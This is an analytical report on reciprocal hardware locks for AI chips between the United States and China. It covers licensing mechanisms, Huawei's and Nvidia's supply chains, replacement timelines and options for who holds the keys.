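# Reciprocal AI chip locks when the rival builds its own chips

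## What a chip lock is and what the bargain asks of each side

A chip lock is a mechanism in or around an AI chip that blocks some or all of its use unless an agreed party keeps approving it. Researchers first worked out such locks mainly to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its approval ran out. Some of them have since proposed using the locks between rival states. A country that leads in AI could lock its own chips and give a rival one of the keys, as evidence that it will not use its lead to dominate, and the rival would do the same in return. The two countries that matter most here are the United States and China, and the exchange is difficult because China makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend line, on a largely domestic supply chain.

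### Why chips, and why a leader might lock its own

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised processors. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, and frontier developers typically use over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data and algorithms also matter, but anyone who obtains them can copy them, which isn't possible with chips. A mechanism that stops chips in bulk therefore stops most of what a state can do at the frontier, even if a few hundred chips stay unlocked. This dependence on chips may weaken. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts more efficient algorithms and training spread over distant sites among the main threats to any control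 that works through hardware.

A leader might want a foreign government to be able to stop its chips because of what that government could otherwise do out of fear. If AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, a small lead could grow very fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that a state far enough ahead could locate its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence, and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. A government that expects this has a reason to act before it happens. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that the lagging state's military and economic leverage is greatest early on, so waiting is a poor strategy for it.

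Analysts disagree on how real the danger is. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker, and others who think espionage would soon erode any lead. They reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack. That seems right, but it weakens the argument, because the case for locks then rests on what Beijing believes as well as on what AI can do, and outsiders have little evidence about what Beijing believes.

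The leading state could promise not to engage in "trampling", the term *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses for threatening another country's survival with an AI lead. The paper explains that such a promise does little because of the commitment problem. The state makes the promise while it still needs trading partners and allies, but once it holds overwhelming power, the penalties for breaking its word look small beside the gains. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may come to want different things when domination is within reach. Making sacrifices to show goodwill doesn't solve the problem either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would willingly make the same sacrifices.

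A step that makes trampling the rival later impossible or harmful to the leader, whatever the leader then wants, could help. Patell and Guest call the strong version a foreclosure guarantee, and a lock with a foreign key holder is one attempt at it. They are fairly cautious about using hardware for this, partly because they worry about whether it is ready and partly because they worry about how much it would cover, since even AI systems without threatening capabilities could contribute to research that yields weapons. But the leader may not need to reassure the rival completely. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample anybody. Given those doubts, a flawed lock might still lower the fear enough to prevent a war. Offering a lock can also serve the leader's own interests. During the Cold War, the United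 States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory because it wanted to avoid war.

### One operating licence, step by step

A locked chip runs on operating licences. An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission, and the signature comes from a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures and its owner keeps it secret; the public key only checks them. Whoever controls a private key that the chip's licences require is a key holder. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal version that could run on existing chips:

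1. The manufacturer stores the key holder's public key in the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. At start-up the chip checks the manufacturer's own signature on that firmware, so the owner cannot swap in a different key.
2. The owner requests a licence, and the key holder signs a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days.
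3. The chip checks the signature. It checks that the ID is its own, which stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, which stops the owner from using one licence twice.
4. The chip records the number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter, and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for a new licence.

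A lock could halt an unlicensed chip completely. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. A milder option would always allow certain basic uses, so that a dispute between governments does not shut down a hospital's software.

The chip stops unless it receives a fresh licence to run. The lock works this way because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an "off" signal. A veto therefore takes effect only when the current licences run out. An owner who expects trouble could stockpile licences, so Petrie proposes that the key holder demand proof that the owner has used up the old ones before issuing more. In a later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre. Shorter licences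 would make the veto faster but accidental shutdowns more frequent, so the two sides would have reason to negotiate over licence length.

### What the guarantee processor and the enclosure add

Firmware alone is a weak lock when the chip's owner is the adversary. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common attack in which the attacker loads altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without the right protections, the check can wrongly pass. A state with good laboratories could take its time trying this on chips in its own buildings.

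*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes two additions. One is a guarantee processor, a small security chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing each way. It checks licences and can stop work that breaks agreed rules. It also signs reports about the work the AI chip does, which extends the idea of attestation, where a device signs a report to prove what hardware and firmware it is running. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip, its makers could publish the whole design. Chinese engineers could then inspect an American lock without seeing Nvidia's trade secrets, and American engineers could inspect a Chinese lock without seeing Huawei's.

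The second addition is a sealed enclosure around both chips. How strong it must be depends on what the chips are meant to do. If they only report on their use, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure need only show afterwards that somebody opened it. If they are meant to block future use, the enclosure must respond to tampering at once by wiping the secret keys or permanently disabling the AI chip, since a government that has decided to leave the bargain openly doesn't care about leaving evidence. IBM and a firm called Private Machines already sell enclosures with the top rating under the US standard for such devices, but these protect small cryptographic processors, and AI chips give off far more heat. Attackers have not publicly broken the current enclosures, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody has shown that they would survive a state's best effort.

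Petrie's off-switch design instead scatters thousands of tiny licence-checkers across the AI chip, each controlling some small function that the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging anything else. Ten thousand would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. But Petrie mainly has in mind a secret billion-dollar project outside any government, and treats an openly hostile state as the "ambitious" case. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would ordinarily have to withstand a hostile state.

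### Where a chip is, what it does, and whether it runs

Location checks, use reports and locks do different jobs and are at very different stages in 2026, though people often discuss them as one technology.

A location check can show a rival where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Trusted servers send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner who slows the reply only makes the chip look farther away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as workable with existing technology but not yet part of export enforcement, although Nvidia has its own location tool. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not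 the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Reporting on use is harder. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Guarantee processors would therefore issue signed receipts, each recording how much work its chip contributed to a result. Together, the receipts could support a claim such as "this model took less than the agreed amount of computation" without revealing anything else. By accounting for all the capacity in a data centre, they could also show that none of it went into a forbidden training run. The chip still could not distinguish some uses, such as searching a computer system for flaws to repair and searching it for flaws to exploit.

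Blocking is the lock's core function, and it has the widest gap between the parts that exist and a finished product. The H100 already has keys fused in at manufacture, firmware checks at start-up and attestation, and Intel has sold licences that unlock features on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. But Ansari, who surveyed 20 mechanisms in April 2026, still places tamper-resistant metering, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences at the research stage. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them. In 2024 Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year. That may well have been technically feasible, but firmware locks are also the kind a state is best placed to break. Governments that wanted this bargain soon would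 have to start with improvised locks, backed by seals, cameras and inspectors.

### The reciprocal bargain

Aarne and Petrie describe the simplest form of the bargain, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing by declining to renew operating licences. Neither would expect to do so often. The power to refuse gives the side that is behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less violent version of a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

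States could also choose something short of a mutual off-switch. Under a verification-only agreement, the chips report how they are used but block nothing, so either government can stop cooperating at any time and the other has to respond by its own means. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the rules can be changed only with the agreed signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, is similarly symmetric. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and verify the caps by tracking chips and checking their use.

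In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, such an agreement is stable if a cheater's chance of winning the race is at most 75%, both sides put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and neither values victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance. As a rough check, if the agreement is worth 1 and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then cheating at these limits is worth 0.9 (the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × 0.75 (the chance of winning) × 1.5 (the value of victory), or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement.

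The 75% figure depends on catching the cheat early, which would be harder if China could make new chips without outside oversight. If late detection raised the cheat's chance of winning to 90%, the same calculation would give about 1.2, and cheating would be worthwhile. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip production could leave even a ruleset agreement by making unlocked chips again. They expect this to be gradual, and Aarne and Petrie add that it would give others a chance to react. Both points are fair for a state that leaves openly, but one that leaves in secret would give no such warning.

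Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because frontier production depends on a few firms, such as TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for the most advanced lithography machines. That reasoning fits American chips well, but it fits Chinese chips only to the extent that China depends on the same firms or opens its own factories to inspection. If China does neither, it could hold a key to nearly all of America's AI computing, while America would hold a key only to the chips China chose to lock, possibly none.

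The first question is what each side can check, both in the locks and in the factories that make the chips. China would also need to rule out secret American data centres. The second question is how much the leader could lose, and how quickly it could field unlocked chips, if the rival withheld licences or cheated. The last is whether the leader's government could agree at all. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse recall that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

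## Comparing the two chip supply chains

A country has an independent supply chain for AI chips if it can design, make and package them without suppliers that the other side can influence. In late 2026, China's chain is only partly independent. Huawei can have complete AI chips made inside China, but only in fairly small numbers and on imported machines, and many of the chips it has sold contain foreign parts. In America's chain, Nvidia gets about 25 times as much computing power a year from its suppliers as Huawei gets from its own, but most of that passes through Taiwan.

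### From design to finished chip in the American chain

An AI chip starts as a design. A factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. It then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Memory makers stack other dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies. A packaging plant joins the logic dies and HBM on a shared base with thousands of tiny wires. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips.

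American firms are strongest at design. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them. Taiwan produces 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and TSMC takes 70% of the revenue of all contract chipmakers, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Nvidia's dependence on TSMC is probably higher than either figure, because both its new Rubin chips and their planned 2028 successors rely on TSMC's processes. TSMC in turn needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print finer patterns in fewer passes.

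SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM supply in 2026. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging.

Chip production in the United States has started but cannot yet replace production in Taiwan. TSMC has a factory running in Arizona, but problems with training, permits and local suppliers have slowed the wider effort. Wafers made there also still need memory and packaging to become finished chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls full self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that factories have approved in advance.

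The American supply chain depends partly on China, the country that would hold the key. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Even a small share matters, because a factory can stop for lack of a single material.

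### How independent Huawei's chain is

China's chip supply chain is most independent at the design stage. Huawei designs the Ascend chips and writes the software that runs on them. Its main 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, is for writing the answer.

Huawei's 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, though the two chips' memory is about equally fast. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Larger systems could work well for some jobs, but traffic between distant chips has to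 share links, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the jobs.

Huawei also now plans to release its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), a report in the Russian computing press. Huawei describes each 960 chip as roughly twice as good as its predecessor. But the number of chips it produces will probably depend on the manufacturing stages rather than the release date.

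**Lithography and fabrication.** SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's newer logic dies. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which come from the Dutch company ASML. It prints the finest layers in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Rubin. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to build machines that could close this gap before 2030, and expects SMIC to stay at roughly the 5-nanometre class until then.

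Extra passes make production slower and riskier, especially for large dies. A simple model gives the share of good dies as e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At that defect rate, only 18% of the 665 mm² dies for Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies for the 950. The 70% is an assumption, so these aren't SMIC's real yields. But the difference in yield may explain why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, giving up some computing power per chip to get more chips that work.

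**Memory.** HBM is the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller firm called XMC have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026:

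- 750,000 use slower memory, which CXMT can probably supply.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smuggling in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

A third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and only about a sixth carry Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

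Prices and sales terms also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) reports that Huawei has told some 960DT customers to find their own HBM, and that smugglers bring memory into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. Huawei has also put off selling its chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

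*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei researchers will describe a custom HBM at a conference in February 2027, with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. Presenting a design is far from mass-producing it, so the more reliable improvement is probably CXMT's expansion, from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects this to cut Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Chinese-made supply from 73 times to 11 times. Foreign memory therefore gives the United States strong leverage over Chinese production now, but a bargain that relied on that leverage would get weaker each year.

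**Packaging** is China's strongest manufacturing stage, because foreign chip firms have sent packaging work to companies such as JCET for decades. Huawei wants to build on this strength by stacking logic dies, starting with phone chips and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. But the machines that bond stacked dies come largely from European firms, and export controls don't cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, one of these firms, rose to 45% by the end of 2025. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

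Foreign firms also made some of the logic dies. A teardown of an Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought TSMC wafers through another company in 2024. Whether Chinese designers can get foreign dies again depends partly on how strictly officials apply the November 2026 rule on Chinese orders at TSMC and Samsung.

In a dispute, Huawei would also lose part of its output within months if it were cut off from foreign memory, but it could go on producing for years without new foreign machines, as long as it could repair those it has.

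### The MATCH Act and the machines already in China

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would stop ASML from supplying chipmaking machines to Chinese customers or maintaining the ones they already have, which could cost the company as much as $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill targets immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, which print through a thin layer of water. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If they refused, Washington could apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

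The bill is not law. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that in late November the bill's supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and ASML, which gets about 20% of this year's sales from China, argues that a ban would only speed up Chinese toolmaking. The argument is plausible, since Chinese factories that lose their best supplier will buy from the next best, though ASML has an obvious interest in making it.

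American policy as a whole could still move toward making deals with China or toward strictly enforcing the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this choice and predicts something in between.

The bill has a drawback for a reciprocal lock that its supporters may not have considered. Cutting off service would slow SMIC down, which would make it harder for China to replace locked chips. But it would also prevent the United States and the Netherlands from offering to keep servicing SMIC's machines for as long as Huawei's chips carried working locks. They would lose the engineers' visits too, which would show roughly how many wafers the machines were printing. Someone designing a reciprocal bargain would probably prefer conditional servicing to a ban.

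### Chips made and computing capacity held

Analysts compare different chips by counting H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to amount to 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei. Other analysts dispute the count, but the Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei even further behind, estimating that its production would not reach half of Nvidia's even if it grew a hundredfold by 2027.

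The unit measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, networking and software. It may overstate Huawei's output, because Huawei's software is less mature. It can also understate chips with fast memory, because memory speed matters when a model is answering users. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its expected output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, compared with about 1% by peak arithmetic.

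That 1% would be about a million H100-equivalents, against nearly 100 million from Nvidia. The 2030 figures are much less certain. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. Huawei would still trail Nvidia, but it could then make in a month or so what it now makes in a year, so a lock agreement based on 2026 figures would need a set date for renegotiation.

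Estimates of each country's existing capacity are less certain than estimates of production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips Chinese firms get through every known route and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's capacity | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
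| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Excluding the remote chips, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are in China, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses as the world total for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly uses trade and production data to place about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. At 72%, the United States would have about 14 million of the 20 million. If it also gets 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it will have roughly 30 million once those chips are running. This rough figure leaves out the year's chips from Google, Amazon and others.

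Chinese-designed chips provide only a third of the computing capacity that Chinese firms can use. TSMC made most of the other chips, and the United States could ask for locks on future orders there without China's help. In January 2026 the US government began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those sales alone could exceed Huawei's output for the year.

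Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated the site's power and number of chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity.

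Horinger also needs more electricity than Colossus 2 for the same work. It can draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946. Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity but 7% of its computing capacity, and needs about two and a half times as much electricity for each H100-equivalent. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a smaller handicap than the shortage of chips.

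Cottier and Bye estimate that nearly all of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Cs, the model in which the teardown found Taiwanese logic and Korean memory. Much of the capacity at Huawei's flagship site may therefore come from the foreign suppliers that China is trying to do without, which makes the site weak evidence of what a fully Chinese supply chain can do.

### What the leader's dependence does to a lock

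Concentrated production makes American chips easier to track and also easier to lock, since workers can fit the locks at TSMC before the chips leave the plant. Chinese inspectors could also compare the number of locked chips that come out of packaging with the number of HBM stacks that the three memory makers ship. A Blackwell chip, for example, carries eight stacks. A large secret batch would have to be missing from several companies' records.

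China's production is also concentrated, with SMIC making the newer logic chips and CXMT making most of the domestic HBM. But American inspectors would still need Beijing's permission to visit their factories.

Allies also have power over America's chip supply because it depends on the same few factories. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This would keep China from using the machines, and nobody has suggested doing it to harm American customers. But shutting them down would also stop production of American chips, and ASML or the Dutch government might make that decision instead of the US government. If the lock bargain failed, the United States would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to help it rebuild.

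Taiwan is the worst case because China could cause the interruption itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the American AI industry. A lock makes this more dangerous because China could use its key to disable the chips the United States already has while a blockade cuts off new ones. The United States would have an alternative if it faced only one of these threats, but both together could leave it with very little unlocked computing power.

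There is a reasonable case that China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But that estimate traces chips through the whole economy, so it is a better measure of the general economic damage from a crisis than of the effect on AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would cut everyone off from Taiwan's output but disrupt Chinese chip production less, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the factories. The economic damage might deter Beijing from blockading Taiwan, but if Beijing went ahead anyway, the damage to China wouldn't replace the chips the United States lost.

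### How long each side would need to replace its chips

Replacement time is how long a side would need to field enough unlocked chips if the bargain failed. What counts as enough depends on the purpose, so the estimates here use two targets. One is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2 and enough for one project at the frontier. The other is 4 million, somewhat more than ChinaTalk's median for all the capacity China can use. The estimates are rough, and they rest on these assumptions:

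- Each side has an unlocked design ready and starts with no unlocked chips.
- The first new chips start work after nine months. That allows five months from wafer to finished chip, the delay in Epoch AI's model of HBM supply, and four months from sale to operation, which Cottier and Bye assume for Huawei.
- Production stays at 2026 rates. The United States gets 72% of Nvidia's output. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing, as Epoch AI assumes, which puts the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year.
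- With Taiwan cut off, the United States needs another 12 months to set up packaging elsewhere. It then gets 5% to 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output, all of which it keeps. This share is a guess.
- In the same crisis China loses its foreign memory. It keeps the Ascend 950s that can use Chinese memory, and other Chinese designers lose output in proportion, which leaves about 0.6 million H100-equivalents a year.

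| Case | New unlocked supply a year, H100-equivalents | Time to 1.1 million | Time to 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, normal conditions | 16.6 million | 10 months | 1 year |
| United States, Taiwan cut off | 1.15–2.3 million | 27–32 months | 3.5–5.2 years |
| China, normal conditions | 1.1 million | 21 months | 4.4 years |
| China, Taiwan cut off | 0.6 million | 31 months | 7.4 years |

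Under normal conditions, the United States would recover much faster than its rival. It could have a frontier-sized cluster within a year, though replacing its full 30 million H100-equivalents would take about two and a half years at 2026 rates. If Taiwan were cut off, the two countries would need about the same time to build a frontier-sized cluster.

The Chinese rows of the table apply only if the agreement covers existing chips as well as new ones, an assumption that favors the United States. If China kept its existing Ascend chips outside the agreement, it would already have most of the 1.1 million on the day the agreement failed. It might not have them in one place or be able to use them well together, but it wouldn't need to wait for a factory to make them.

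Growth in production would also change these replacement times. Nvidia's output is roughly doubling each year, which shortens the time the US would need to replace its chips in normal conditions but helps little in a disruption if the growth is in Taiwan. China's replacement times would fall as CXMT makes more HBM, though in 2027 some of that increase will only make up for the exhausted stockpile.

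Policy could improve the American figure for a Taiwan crisis more than any other, but more wafers alone wouldn't help much. Raising the share of wafers made outside Taiwan from 10% to 20% would mean reaching the smaller target about three months sooner. Having packaging plants and memory contracts ready before the crisis would save the whole 12-month set-up period, cutting the wait from 27–32 months to 15–20.

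## Choosing what to lock and who holds the keys

The damage from a failed bargain would depend on how much of America's computing the locks covered, because replacing all of the country's AI chips would take far longer than building one frontier-sized cluster. Before choosing who holds the keys, the two governments would have to agree on which chips carry locks, what work the locks block, how long a licence lasts and what a chip can still do without a licence.

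### Which chips and which work

The widest agreement would lock every AI chip in both countries' data centres, including those already running. Aarne and Petrie suggest using chipmakers' records to take a census of existing chips, then recalling some of the chips to fit locks. They would probably exempt gaming chips. Petrie's firmware scheme might add locks to installed H100s without a recall, and to Huawei's installed Ascend chips if they have similar security features.

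Locking only new chips would be easier. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that one of its proposals is to give each side kill switches on computing capacity that the other builds after the deal. This would bind the United States sooner, because American capacity is growing faster. If every chip made in 2026 carried a lock, then once they were all running, locked chips would make up a little over half of American capacity and, excluding imports, less than 40% of Chinese capacity.

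The narrowest option is to lock only the clusters that train frontier models. Aarne and Petrie see limited value in this, since a government willing to break the rules openly could move the work to unlocked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten instead set a compute threshold that covers any group of chips powerful enough to break the agreement. As algorithms improve, the threshold has to fall, which brings smaller sites into scope.

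The governments also have to choose what the locks block. Blocking everything is simplest, because the chip only has to check for a valid licence. A lock that blocks only large training runs would do less economic harm, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly aims to cap training while preserving today's applications. But each chip would have to detect a large run from only its own part of the job. A training cap would also leave a rival with reason to worry. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more chips could use them to run AI research assistants that keep finding better algorithms.

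A stricter version would require every party to sign each large training run before it starts. Ansari rates this as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer.

Proposals for AI treaties haven't converged on any of these options. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches, three include firmware licensing and four require approval before training.

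One promising compromise is to separate the chips that develop AI from the chips that serve users. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto could cover the development chips, while the user-serving chips ran under fixed rules that prevented their use for research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes restricting chips to inference (running models that are already trained). It proposes adding this restriction even after manufacture, through firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences. The research-assistant problem would remain, so the rules would also have to limit which models those chips could run.

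### How long a licence lasts and what works without it

A refusal to renew takes effect gradually. If owners renewed seven-day licences at evenly spread times, half the chips would still be running three and a half days after the key holder stopped signing, and none after a week. Rule updates could be less frequent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mandatory update every three months, while Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first versions, so that engineers can fix mistakes quickly.

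If a network failed, licences could still travel by satellite link or on hand-carried storage devices, as Petrie suggests. A diplomatic dispute usually takes longer to resolve. A one-week licence may suit a lock meant to stop a dangerous project. For a veto meant mainly as leverage, a month or more seems better, because the governments could settle a dispute before ordinary users lost service.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips shut down or slow severely when their licensed budget runs out. Thirty million H100-equivalents slowed to 1% of their performance would still provide 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Slow chips scattered over many sites would be much less useful for training than that total suggests, but the fallback level is clearly worth negotiating.

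Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective fallback called a baseline ruleset. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster with a limited connection to the outside world. It could also run specific jobs that the authorities had approved as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. But nobody could reliably change the baseline later, so any loophole would remain, as would permission to run a model that turned out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the hardware could support such a baseline.

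A generous fallback reduces the key holder's leverage because the other side loses less. It may also make the threat more believable, since a government is more willing to withhold licences if essential services keep running.

### Who signs

In Petrie's off-switch design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so governments could not replace a chip's key holders after it is made. The table compares five arrangements for holding the keys, each applied to both countries' chips. The quorum is assumed to have five states with one vote each and to require three signatures for a licence.

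| Whose signature a licence needs | Who can stop whose chips | What happens if one party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | China can stop American chips, and the United States can stop Chinese chips | The other side's chips stop as their licences run out |
| Both sides jointly | Either government can stop any chip in either country | Any chip it refuses to license stops, even if the other government signs |
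| A quorum of states | Any three of the five states, acting together, can stop any chip | Nothing, if three others sign |
| Any one of several states | Only all the states together can stop a chip | Nothing, because the owner can go to another state |
| A neutral escrow agent | The agent can stop any chip; neither government can do so directly | If a government objects, the agent applies the agreed conditions; if the agent refuses, the chips stop |

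Giving the rival the only key would weaken export controls. An American chip smuggled into China could run there on a Chinese licence, since only Beijing's signature would be needed. Joint signing avoids this because Washington could refuse to license the smuggled chip.

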